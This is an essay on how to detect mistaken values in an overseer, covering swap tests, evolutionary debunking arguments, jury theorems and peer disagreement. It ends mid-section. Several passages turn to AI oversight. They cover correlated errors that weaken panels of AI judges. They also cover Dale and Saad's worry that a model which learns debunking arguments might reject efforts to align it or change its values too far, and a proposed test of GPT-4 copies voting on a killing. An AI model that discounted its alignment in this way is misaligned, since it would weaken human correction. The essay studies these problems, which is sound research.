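Tests that rely on imagination depend on the overseer's honesty and on how well she can picture another life, but a swap test doesn't. The tester changes one detail of a case, such as a name or an ethnic group, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the verdict changes. The relief overseer fails this test, and the ratio between her two verdicts shows the weight she applied. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on Rawls for a related idea, in which decision-makers deliberately remain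 ignorant of facts that could bias them. Such blinding can prevent unequal treatment but doesn't measure it as a swap test can.

In a swap test published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Applicants with names common among white Americans received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with names common among Black Americans. Bertrand and Mullainathan didn't need to know who deserved the jobs, because random assignment made the two sets of applicants equally qualified on average.

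The same method works on language models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several leading models screen job applications and varied the applicants' names. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, so a test only for the bias that Bertrand and Mullainathan found would have missed this one.

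A swap test doesn't reveal whether unequal treatment comes from a false belief about suffering or from a value. The case can isolate the value only if it states how much each person suffers and the overseer believes it. A name can also suggest more than ethnicity, such as social class.

The tester also has to decide which details should make no difference. Exchanging the ages of the two ventilator patients may change a doctor's decision. People who want to save as many years of life as possible think it should, since the 25-year-old would gain 55 years and the 65-year-old only 15. Those who prefer "first come, first served" regard favoring the younger patient as age discrimination. Likewise, random names can show that race changed how the models treated Black applicants, but someone who supports preferences that make up for past disadvantage may not consider that a mistake.

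### Is impartiality already part of ethics?

Hare thought the tester doesn't need to add a value, because impartiality follows from what "ought" and "I" mean. He argued that when the overseer imagines being a member of the group, she takes on that person's preferences as her own, and because she is judging every position at once, she must weigh everyone's preferences equally. Gale, in *Hare's Error*, accepts much of Hare's outlook but denies that his analysis of moral words leads to his utilitarian conclusion, which is at best one of several principles consistent with it. The case of the fanatic supports Gale's view, because the fanatic uses "ought" consistently in every position and still rejects equal weights. Hare himself allowed that anyone can avoid the demands of morality by declining to make moral judgments.

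So the requirement that similar cases get similar verdicts may well be formal, but it allows a weight of 0.3. Ruling that weight out takes the requirement that everyone's interests count equally, which is a value. The test can still be useful, since most people already accept some form of impartiality. If the overseer believes that a hiring manager should ignore applicants' ethnicity, the tester can ask why a relief official shouldn't do the same. She might answer that jobs should go to the best applicant, while aid may go first to people she feels closer to. She wouldn't have contradicted herself, so the tester would then have to argue with her about what relief is for.

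## The case for checking where a value came from

An overseer who says that aid should go first to the people she feels closer to may have all her facts right and hold no contradictory views. A tester can still ask how she came to hold this view. If whatever led her to it would have done so whether or not it was right, she has less reason to trust it. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument.

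Debunking arguments appeal to anyone worried about lock-in because they test a judgment by its causes instead of its fit with other judgments. Records, surveys and experiments provide facts about causes, so a debunking argument might count against a value that agrees with everything else the overseer believes.

### How a debunking argument works

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you should stop relying on it, because the pill would have worked just as well if the belief were false.

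Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

1. **Causal premise:** process X explains why a person believes that p.
2. **Epistemic premise:** X does not track the truth about p.
3. **Conclusion:** the person's belief that p is unjustified.

A coin toss is the clearest example of a process that doesn't track the truth. When such a process explains only part of a belief, it supports only the weaker conclusion that the belief deserves less trust than it had.

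The causal premise is harder to satisfy than it seems, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no objection to relativity. Kahane also mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, the disease might only have started Marx looking for reasons, and he might have kept the views because the reasons were good. To debunk a belief, the suspect process has to explain it so fully that nothing that tracks the truth could have played a role. This is easiest with intuitions, because people have no further reasons to give for them, and many basic values rest on intuitions.

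Suppose that 90% of people who grow up in the overseer's town come to feel that the group matters less, and that 90% would feel this even if the group's suffering mattered just as much as anyone's. Her feeling is then equally likely whether or not the discount is right, so, like the testimony of the witnesses who guessed, it is no evidence for the discount. Her neighbours' agreement adds no evidence either. Derek Parfit made this point about attitudes that evolution has given to everyone. We would all share them even if they were unjustified, so our sharing them is no evidence in their favour.

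### Debunking some values and keeping others

The best-known selective debunking argument targets the common reaction to the footbridge case, that pushing the man is wrong. Joshua Greene suggests that our ancestors lived with hand-to-hand violence for so long that they evolved a strong aversion to it, but that killing from a distance by throwing a switch is too recent for evolution to have had any effect. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, uses this explanation against the reaction because he sees no moral significance in whether a method of killing was available a million years ago or became available two hundred years ago.

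In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer applied the same approach to a problem that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not solve. Sidgwick found it rational both to pursue one's own good and to count everyone's good equally, and he couldn't show that either principle should give way. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families, but can't explain why anyone would believe that a stranger's good matters as much as their own. They therefore think this explanation undermines our reasons for partiality but not those for impartial benevolence. Michael Huemer, who calls his position revisionary intuitionism, hopes more generally that studying evolution will help people identify and correct for biases in their moral judgments.

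The relief overseer looks like a good target. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) notes that humans have a deep tendency to see out-group membership as a reason to treat someone worse. Her explanation is that people with this tendency left more descendants because they gave most of their help to relatives and to those likely to return it. The argument against the overseer would then go as follows.

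1. In-group bias explains why she gives the group's suffering a weight of 0.3.
2. In-group bias leads people to discount outsiders whether or not outsiders' suffering matters less.
3. So she is not justified in using 0.3.

A tester could investigate step 1. If in-group bias is the cause, members of the disfavoured group should discount her group in much the same way, and a child from her family who grew up in the other group should favour that group. If only her group discounted the other, the tester would have to look for another cause, such as a false belief held only by her group.

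The tester would not need the evolutionary details. Kahane admits that nobody has come close to filling them in, but he thinks it may be enough to show that the premise is clearly more plausible than the alternative, that the belief came from a process that tracks the truth. Showing that the bias came from genetic drift rather than adaptation wouldn't help the overseer either, since its origin would then be even more a matter of chance.

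### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Similar reasoning casts doubt on values that hardly anyone wants to give up. Darwin remarked that if humans had evolved in the conditions of hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street and Joyce both use this kind of observation to draw conclusions about morality as a whole.

Street argues against realism about every kind of value, not only moral value. She starts by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay help. We would expect selection to favour these values, and chimpanzees seem to have simple versions of some of them. The realist has to explain how this influence is related to the truth about value, and Street thinks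 both possible answers fail.

If the evolutionary influences on our values have no relation to the truth about what is valuable, then relying on those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could arrive only by luck. A realist might reply that people can correct their values through reflection. Street answers that reflection always judges some values by others, so if evolution has distorted all of our values, it has also distorted the ones we use to judge the rest. Her argument extends the worry about lock-in from one badly brought-up overseer to the entire species.

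The realist could say instead that selection favoured our ancestors' ability to recognise moral truths, as it favoured their ability to see predators. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who judged that they should feed their children fed them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgment was true. This explanation doesn't need moral truths, and it makes clear how the judgments helped. It also explains why people tend to discount the interests of out-groups. A realist who rejects this tendency can hardly explain it as the perception of a moral truth.

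Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends in the end on our own attitudes. Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified, though he thinks we may have practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction.

Kahane points out that debunking arguments make sense only if there is an independent truth that a belief can get wrong. If Street is right that the relief overseer's values determine what is valuable for her, in-group bias may explain her discount without giving her any reason to doubt it.

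### Whether the debunking can stop

Even if we grant an independent moral truth, an evolutionary argument meant to debunk only some values may debunk others too. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's principle tells us to count everyone's good equally but not what anyone's good consists of. They also need a belief such as that suffering is bad, which has about as clear an evolutionary explanation as any value could. Street gives the example of a creature that enjoys the sensation of its bones breaking, which would leave few descendants. So an evolutionary argument strong enough to remove the overseer's discount may also remove her reason for running a relief programme, because it could leave her counting everyone's suffering equally with no grounds for thinking that suffering is bad.

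Making a debunked concern more impartial doesn't justify it. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone objects that his backyard is nothing special, and that if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Kahane thinks the same applies to concern for others. If the origin of our concern for those close to us discredits that concern, extending it to strangers by argument won't justify it.

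People can also choose which values to debunk. Singer traces common views about abortion and euthanasia to two thousand years of Christianity. Nietzsche traced Christian morality to the resentment of the weak, and Kahane suspects Nietzsche would have seen Singer's utilitarianism as another product of that resentment. A tester who investigates only the origins of discounts won't find reasons to debunk any other values.

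One reply is that debunking can lower confidence in two beliefs by different amounts. *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty* (2022) argues that evolutionary considerations could make utilitarianism more important in practice even if they undermine belief in it, as long as they undermine its rivals more. This depends on letting uncertainty about values affect what we do, just as uncertainty about facts does. Suppose the overseer gives probability p to equal weights and the rest to her discount. The expected weight of a group member's harm, with anyone else's fixed at 1, is

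p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7p.

Her ranking of the three relief programmes reverses once the weight passes 0.4, which happens when p is above 1/7 (about 14%). So a debunking argument could reverse her decisions while leaving her fairly confident that the discount is right.

But the answer depends on the unit. If we fix a group member's harm at 1 instead, the discount implies that anyone else's harm counts for 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Her ranking then reverses only when p is above 5/14, or about 36%. Dale and Saad note that comparing moral views in this way is a standing problem for this approach to moral uncertainty, and here the choice of unit decides the ranking for any p between 14% and 36%.

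Another way to limit the damage is to look for a more recent cause. Suppose the overseer picked up her discount as a child from wartime radio broadcasts. The broadcasts explain the discount, but not why she thinks pain is bad, which she would have believed anyway. Doubting the discount because it came from the broadcasts therefore gives no reason to doubt her other values. This argument has the same form as an evolutionary one.

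### Whether the origin does any work

Selim Berker has a different objection to Singer and Greene. He thinks their best argument is that people object to the footbridge killing because it is up close and personal, that this makes no moral difference, and that the objection therefore deserves no weight. But brain scans and evolutionary history can't establish that a feature makes no moral difference. That takes a moral judgment, and once someone has made it, the argument no longer needs the science. It would be just as strong if the reaction had evolved recently or had nothing to do with emotion.

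Berker also doubts that Greene has found the feature people respond to. He describes a case in which five people are on a wheeled platform in the trolley's path. You can push them clear, but the platform will then roll down a hill and crush a bystander. That seems up close and personal, yet he expects people to approve of the push. Berker accepts that science may help identify which features drive a judgment, and that this could be useful. But he thinks we need moral argument to decide whether those features matter.

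This objection is serious for the relief case. A swap test has already shown that the overseer responds to ethnicity. If the tester may assume that ethnicity makes no difference to how much suffering matters, then 0.3 is wrong, whatever caused it. Otherwise, a history of in-group bias does not settle whether favouring one's own group is a bias or a duty.

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, prefers a standard on which a debunker must show that we have good reason to think a belief *mistaken*. A stricter standard would have us give up any belief unless we have a good reason, independent of the belief itself, to think it true. Nobody can give such a reason for their values as a whole, but nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on perception either. The stricter standard would therefore discredit every belief we have, whether or not evolution shaped it. By the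 standard Vavova prefers, the possibility that the overseer's values are coherent and wrong isn't enough reason to give them up, since anybody's values could be.

The modest principle makes it harder to debunk all of morality. A debunker has to show that the beliefs evolution favoured differ from the true ones, which requires knowing something about which ones are true. Vavova gives the example of racism. It may once have been adaptive to distrust people who looked different, and we think it is wrong to discriminate by race, so here the adaptive belief differs from the true one. But a debunker who has set aside every moral belief can't use this example, because it relies on the belief that discrimination is wrong.

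That may be too strict. If someone learned that a drug had scrambled her moral judgment, she would have reason to doubt all her moral beliefs without first working out which were false. In the relief case, though, the tester questions only one value and can argue from the others. But this overseer doesn't hold the belief Vavova uses, that racial discrimination is wrong.

### Third-factor replies

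Realists can accept Street's account of evolution and answer her by looking for a third factor that connects what evolution favours with what is good. David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, evolution pushed us towards roughly the right values by giving us values that promote survival, even though no ancestor perceived a moral truth. Erik Wielenberg instead assumes that people have rights. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma poses no new problem for them.

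Street calls such replies trivially question-begging, because they assume the truth of values whose reliability is in doubt. Vavova agrees that there is something suspicious about them. She compares them to the reasoning of a dogmatist who is so sure of a belief that he dismisses any evidence against it as misleading.

Third-factor accounts also do little to separate good values from bad ones. The overseer who believes in closeness can build one of her own. She assumes that loyalty to one's own people is good, observes that evolution made humans loyal to their own people, and concludes that evolution pushed her towards the truth. Anyone who finds this less convincing than Enoch's account probably thinks that survival is good but that loyalty doesn't justify a weight of 0.3.

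### Which origins count against a value

Some origins undermine a value on almost any moral view. Suppose the overseer took her weight from a training manual, and the tester discovers that the printer set 0.3 where the draft had 1. The tester still needs a premise about morality to conclude that the overseer should stop relying on the manual, namely that misprints have no connection with how much people's suffering matters. But the overseer would accept that premise, as would people who disagree about nearly everything else in ethics. If nothing else supports her weight, she has lost her only reason for it without having to adopt anyone else's values. Wartime broadcasts are almost as damaging an origin if their makers chose the message to keep soldiers fighting and would have broadcast it whatever the enemy were like.

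In-group bias is weaker evidence because the overseer may not accept that it leads people astray. She can say that growing up among her own people taught her what she owes them. To debunk her discounting of outsiders' suffering, the tester must assume that belonging to her group has nothing to do with how much a person's suffering matters, which is nearly the conclusion the tester wants to establish. Learning where her view came from could still change her mind if she already half accepts that assumption. If she learns that the other group discounts her people's suffering just as confidently, she might wonder why her own feeling should be the accurate one.

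Debunking can break lock-in when the overseer herself agrees that the cause of her value had nothing to do with the truth. It won't give her a new weight, because finding the misprint shows only that her source was bad. The manual's author may have had no better reason for writing 1.

### Debunking and AI alignment

Many technical proposals for alignment aim to make AI systems do what people want. Dale and Saad point out that if evolution discredits some of people's values, these proposals may pass those values on. They suggest that a procedure for combining many people's preferences might leave out those of people whose preferences come largely from debunked beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. That would exclude the relief overseer's ratings. By the same reasoning, there might be no justification for leaving out the preferences of digital minds if humans turned out to dismiss them only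 because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. Whoever runs the procedure would need the same contested premises as the tester, and could easily exclude people simply for holding unpopular values.

Dale and Saad are more worried about AI systems that assess debunking arguments for themselves. Developers might train a system to accept the argument that favouring our own species is unjustified because the preference comes from tribal instincts. The system might then apply the lesson too widely and stop valuing friends and family. Mishandling debunking arguments could make a safe system dangerous, although handling them well isn't enough to ensure safety. Keeping such arguments away from a capable system probably wouldn't work, because it could find them online or reconstruct them. Dale and Saad would therefore rather have systems that change their values too little than too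 much, as long as people can correct them later.

When the overseer is a model, it has its values because people trained it to have them. Dale and Saad warn that a system sensitive to the origins of its values might question any attempt to align it with human values, since it would know that humans often shape one another's values in ways that have little to do with truth. But training alone is a poor reason to distrust a value. A model that learned a weight of 0.3 from the relief overseer's ratings would have learned 1 from an impartial person's. To find out whether the weight has a bad origin, someone has to ask where the raters got it.

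As a safeguard, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They sketch a test with three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4: a utilitarian, a deontologist (who holds that some acts are wrong even when they bring about better results) and a believer in common-sense morality. The tester would show the copies invented evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the victim was imaginary, and a single vote against would prevent the killing. The idea is that different debunking arguments would mislead different members, so the parliament would usually do nothing. Doing nothing is a good outcome in that test, but members who disagreed about the group's weight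 might never fund any of the three relief programmes if they had to choose between them.

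## The case for comparing overseers who differ

Checking the relief overseer's judgments against one another can't reveal an error that leaves them consistent, but comparing them with the judgments of someone who doesn't share the error can. Suppose she ranks Programme B above Programme A, and a second overseer ranks A above B. If one programme is better, at least one overseer is wrong, and a tester can know this without knowing which programme is better.

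### What a disagreement proves

The tester can also work out a minimum number of errors. Suppose the two overseers each compare the same 100 pairs of programmes, with no ties allowed, and disagree about 30. Exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of them has made 15 or more mistakes and is at most 85% accurate.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to AI models that grade other models' work. The user sets a standard, such as requiring every judge to grade at least half of the answers of each type correctly. A program then considers every possible answer key and raises an alarm if no key would let all the judges meet the standard.

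The alarm never goes off when all the judges have met the standard. But like other consistency checks, it can't show which judge is wrong or detect a mistake they all share. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that an alarm may also mean the questions have no correct answers, a serious possibility for questions about values.

### Condorcet's theorem

A vote might show who is wrong when a disagreement alone doesn't. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. His theorem assumes that judges choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each judge independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the group grows, counting only odd-sized groups to avoid ties.

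For 11 judges, a correct majority means that at least six are right. The probability of that is

Σ C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 11. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so voting has made things worse.

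Correlated errors weaken both effects. Suppose that with probability c all the judges follow the same source, such as a newspaper, and otherwise they judge independently. If the source is right as often as any one judge, the correlation between any two judges' errors is c.

| Correlation between judges' errors | 11 judges, each right 60% of the time | 101 judges, each right 60% of the time | 11 judges, each right 40% of the time |
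|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 98% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 79% | 32% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding more judges could not raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because half the time they all repeat one source.

Judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes such as shared evidence, a shared language and a hot courtroom. In principle, we can remove the correlation a common cause creates by considering only cases where that cause is present. If every juror heard the same lying witness, their remaining errors may well be independent. But jurors who heard a convincing liar are probably right less than half the time, so a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence,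 because the assumptions that make judges' errors independent tend to include cases in which the judges do worse than chance.

The relief overseer's town may be such a case. If everyone there grew up hearing the same wartime broadcasts about the group, her neighbours may be right about most things and still do worse than chance when judging how much the group's suffering counts. Polling more of them would then make a wrong answer more likely.

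### How often AI judges share mistakes

Developers often have several AI models judge the same output, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that these mistakes overlap heavily. They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks. A model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

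In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% correct. When the researchers scored multiple-choice versions of the questions against an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike.

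A standard formula shows how much information a panel loses this way. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average error rate is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Two papers from 2026 apply it to AI panels: Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
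|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five openly released models, each with two styles of instruction (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five openly released ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading models made the panel more independent, though not always more accurate. The majority vote of those three models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven models.

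Kohli had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as these models. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so the experiment could not have exposed a mistake that most people make.

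Judges can also agree about moral cases for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and language models to judge 500 ethical cases and explain their answers. The models often gave the same verdict as most of the people but explained it differently, for instance by giving more or less attention to harm, promises or what someone deserved. Two judges who reason differently could agree on every case in a test and still disagree on a new one.

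### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement can still reveal which judges are more accurate, if their errors are independent. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate error rates in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. As Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, describe it, the usual procedure starts by treating the majority's answers as correct. It then has two steps:

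1. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing the judge's answers with the current best guesses.
2. Make new best guesses, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate.

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

A simple case shows why this can work. Let pᵢ be the probability that judge i answers a yes-or-no question correctly, whichever answer is right, and let sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. A judge who guesses has an s of 0, and a perfect judge has an s of 1. If errors are independent, judges i and j agree with probability

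(1 + sᵢsⱼ) / 2.

Suppose that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then s₁s₂ = 0.48, s₁s₃ = 0.32 and s₂s₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives s₁² = 0.64, so s₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third.

But s₁ could also be −0.8, since its square is 0.64 as well. In that case the judges are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and they agree exactly as often as before. From the votes alone, we can't tell the correct answers from the same answers all reversed. Parisi and colleagues suggest resolving this by assuming that most judges do better than chance.

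That is usually a safe assumption about facts. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimated the accuracy of computer classifiers from their agreement with one another and from logical rules, such as the rule that nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive categories. On four real data sets, the estimates were within a few percentage points of the true figures.

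The assumption that most overseers beat chance determines what the tester concludes about the relief overseer's weight. Suppose nine overseers weight the group at 0.3 and a tenth weights it at 1. On every pair of programmes that the two weights rank in opposite orders, the nine agree with one another and disagree with the tenth. The votes are perfectly consistent with either the nine or the tenth being right about all these pairs. Given that assumption, the tester rates the tenth as the worst judge on the panel.

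Overseers' accuracy on factual questions may not show the tester which of them to rely on about values. An overseer who is good at counting wells may be bad at judging how much people's suffering matters.

Correlated errors are a problem here too. Parisi and colleagues show that a small group of colluding judges leaves a detectable pattern in the agreements, so the tester can reduce the group's influence. A group that makes up most of the panel is much harder to deal with. In Kohli's experiment, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

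### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published another method in 2017, which can overturn the majority. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains how it works. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that got more votes than people predicted on average.

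Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% wrongly say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%. Only 60% actually say yes, so the method picks "no", which is surprisingly popular, with 40% of the vote instead of the expected 16%.

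The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that more people give than respondents predicted. Prelec and colleagues tested it on questions with answers they could look up, such as state capitals, skin lesion diagnoses and artwork prices. It works on these questions because the people who know the answer also understand why others get it wrong. A trial on moral questions could show which answers were surprisingly popular, but without an answer key it couldn't show whether they were correct.

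In the relief case, the method would find the right weight only if people who are right about it are also better at predicting what others think, and nobody has shown that this holds for values. If 80% of the town supports the discount and people expect 90% to support it, equal weights are surprisingly popular. Those who reject the discount may have noticed something that their neighbours missed. But people would also underestimate a minority that kept its opinion to itself. If some townspeople wanted the group to get no relief at all and were ashamed to say so, that view could be surprisingly popular too.

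### Whether to move towards the other side

Philosophers have a related debate about peer disagreement, which is disagreement between people who are equally well informed and good at reasoning. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Both are usually reliable, and neither has had more wine or coffee than the other. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own figure, since either could easily have made the mistake. Thomas Kelly has defended the opposite view, that if one friend did the sum correctly, the other's mistake is no reason for her to doubt it.

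The advice to move closer is most convincing when both people have a record of past success. The friends have one because they have split many bills and later checked their answers with a calculator. As Brandt objected, moral judgments have no such record.

Adam Elga thinks we should give a peer's opinion as much weight as our own, but he doubts that this often applies to disputes such as abortion. The two sides tend to disagree about so many related moral questions that neither has reason to regard the other as equally reliable. The relief overseer could say the same about a critic who rejects her views on loyalty, family and nationality as well as her discount. By this reasoning, she could most easily ignore the people whose values differ most from hers.

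If overseers average their weights, the result depends on who takes part. When nine overseers weight the group at 0.3 and one at 1, the average is 0.37 and the ranking stays B, C, A. With eight at 0.3 and two at 1, the average is 0.44 and the ranking reverses. Averaging also moves those two overseers from 1 to 0.44, which makes their weights worse if 1 was correct.

### Whether anyone has to be wrong

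All of these methods treat a disagreement as a sign that someone has made a mistake. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects that starting point. Leibo and colleagues think much work on AI alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think alignment researchers can likewise do without convergence.

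Leibo and colleagues borrow two labels from Scott Alexander: Mistake Theory, which attributes disagreements to ignorance, bias or bad reasoning, and Conflict Theory, which attributes them to people's different interests, histories and ways of life. They favour Conflict Theory because many disagreements seem to persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They would have communities adapt AI systems to their own norms and would rely on institutions such as courts, legislatures and negotiation to keep the peace between communities.

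On this view, the disagreement between the relief overseer and her critic doesn't prove that either is mistaken. A procedure would have to settle how much aid the group gets, and a fair one would presumably give the group a say. Having a say could protect its members better than a philosophical argument that the overseer ignores. But if the town ran the procedure alone, the discount might become one of its local norms. Leibo and colleagues would still defend some widely held norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, as practical principles that keep different communities living together, but they wouldn't claim that these are timeless truths.

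A lasting disagreement is also only weak evidence that nobody is wrong. People have argued for generations about factual questions that have answers, and someone who benefits from a mistake has a reason to keep making it. Still, Condorcet's theorem and the methods for estimating accuracy apply only where there is a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether values can be correct is controversial. If they can't, a panel's vote may still be a fair way to decide, but it is evidence only of what the panel wants.

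### Who is missing from the panel

Overseers from a single culture may agree because they all learned the same thing. Leibo and colleagues argue that people can't tell from inside their own culture which of their moral principles other cultures share. The townspeople may feel as certain about the discount as about the rule against murder.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of training AI systems on crowdsourced moral judgments, argues that the average judgment often reflects the majority or the status quo and isn't correct just because it is the average. It also warns that one population's moral judgments may not carry over to another.

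Language models learn from text by people in many different social positions, and *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that they could provide a "view from everywhere". But it also warns that a model's apparent neutrality may come from the people who rated its answers, or from the kinds of writing that dominate its training data. Consulting models from several companies may not help much if they all learned from similar material, though the studies of shared errors have mostly measured mistakes about facts and reasoning.

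The most useful people to add to the relief panel are those whose likely biases differ from the overseer's, starting with members of the group the overseer undervalues. Such groups' views have often been missing when others decided what they were owed, as enslaved people's views were from many debates about slavery. But members of the group may be biased too. Suppose an overseer from the group weights her own people at 1 and everyone else at 0.3. If the tester averages her weights with the original overseer's, both groups end up at 0.65, so they count equally and the ranking becomes A, C, B. The two biases cancel out only because the tester gave each side one vote, which already assumes that the groups are equals. And if both overseers also weight migrant workers at 0.3, they will agree about the migrants, and comparing the overseers' weights will not reveal the error.

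## What would make a value mistaken

Calling it an error that both overseers give less weight to migrant workers assumes a standard for what counts as an error. People on different sides of this debate often have different standards in mind, so defenders of coherence and their critics may both be right.

Philosophers have four main accounts of what makes a value mistaken. These accounts differ on how much error even a perfect cross-check could find.

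### Facts that don't depend on anyone's values

Moral realists judge a value by truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. The course notes *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) give Street's definition of those attitudes, which includes desires, approval, disapproval and judgments about reasons, whether or not the person is aware of them. If realism is true and the right weight is 1, the relief overseer's 0.3 is wrong even if everyone who ever thinks about the matter agrees with her.

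Realists still use coherence, but as a method for finding the facts. According to Street, Brink and another realist, Nicholas Sturgeon, would start with the judgments people already make, give most weight to those that seem most clearly right, such as that Hitler was depraved, and look for the best fit among all these judgments and between them and science. A good fit is at best evidence of truth, as it is for a scientific theory.

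Coherence may be weak evidence that a moral outlook is correct, because many incompatible outlooks are coherent. As Chappell explains in *Knowing What Matters*, critics such as Street add that moral facts don't cause our moral beliefs, so it would be a striking coincidence if our outlook were anywhere near correct. Street compares the realist to someone with a ticket in a huge lottery, who should assume that she has lost. *Moral Lottery* (2011) replies that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how lotteries work, and asks why we should give equal odds to every possible set of values.

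That is a fair reply to the sceptic, but it gives cross-checking no role. Suppose a tester thinks a weight of 1 is 99 times as likely to be right as a weight of 0.3. An overseer who applies 0.3 consistently will pass the consistency checks whichever weight is right, so her passing leaves the tester's odds at 99 to 1. If the overseer started with the opposite odds, hers won't change either.

### A standard made of the person's own values

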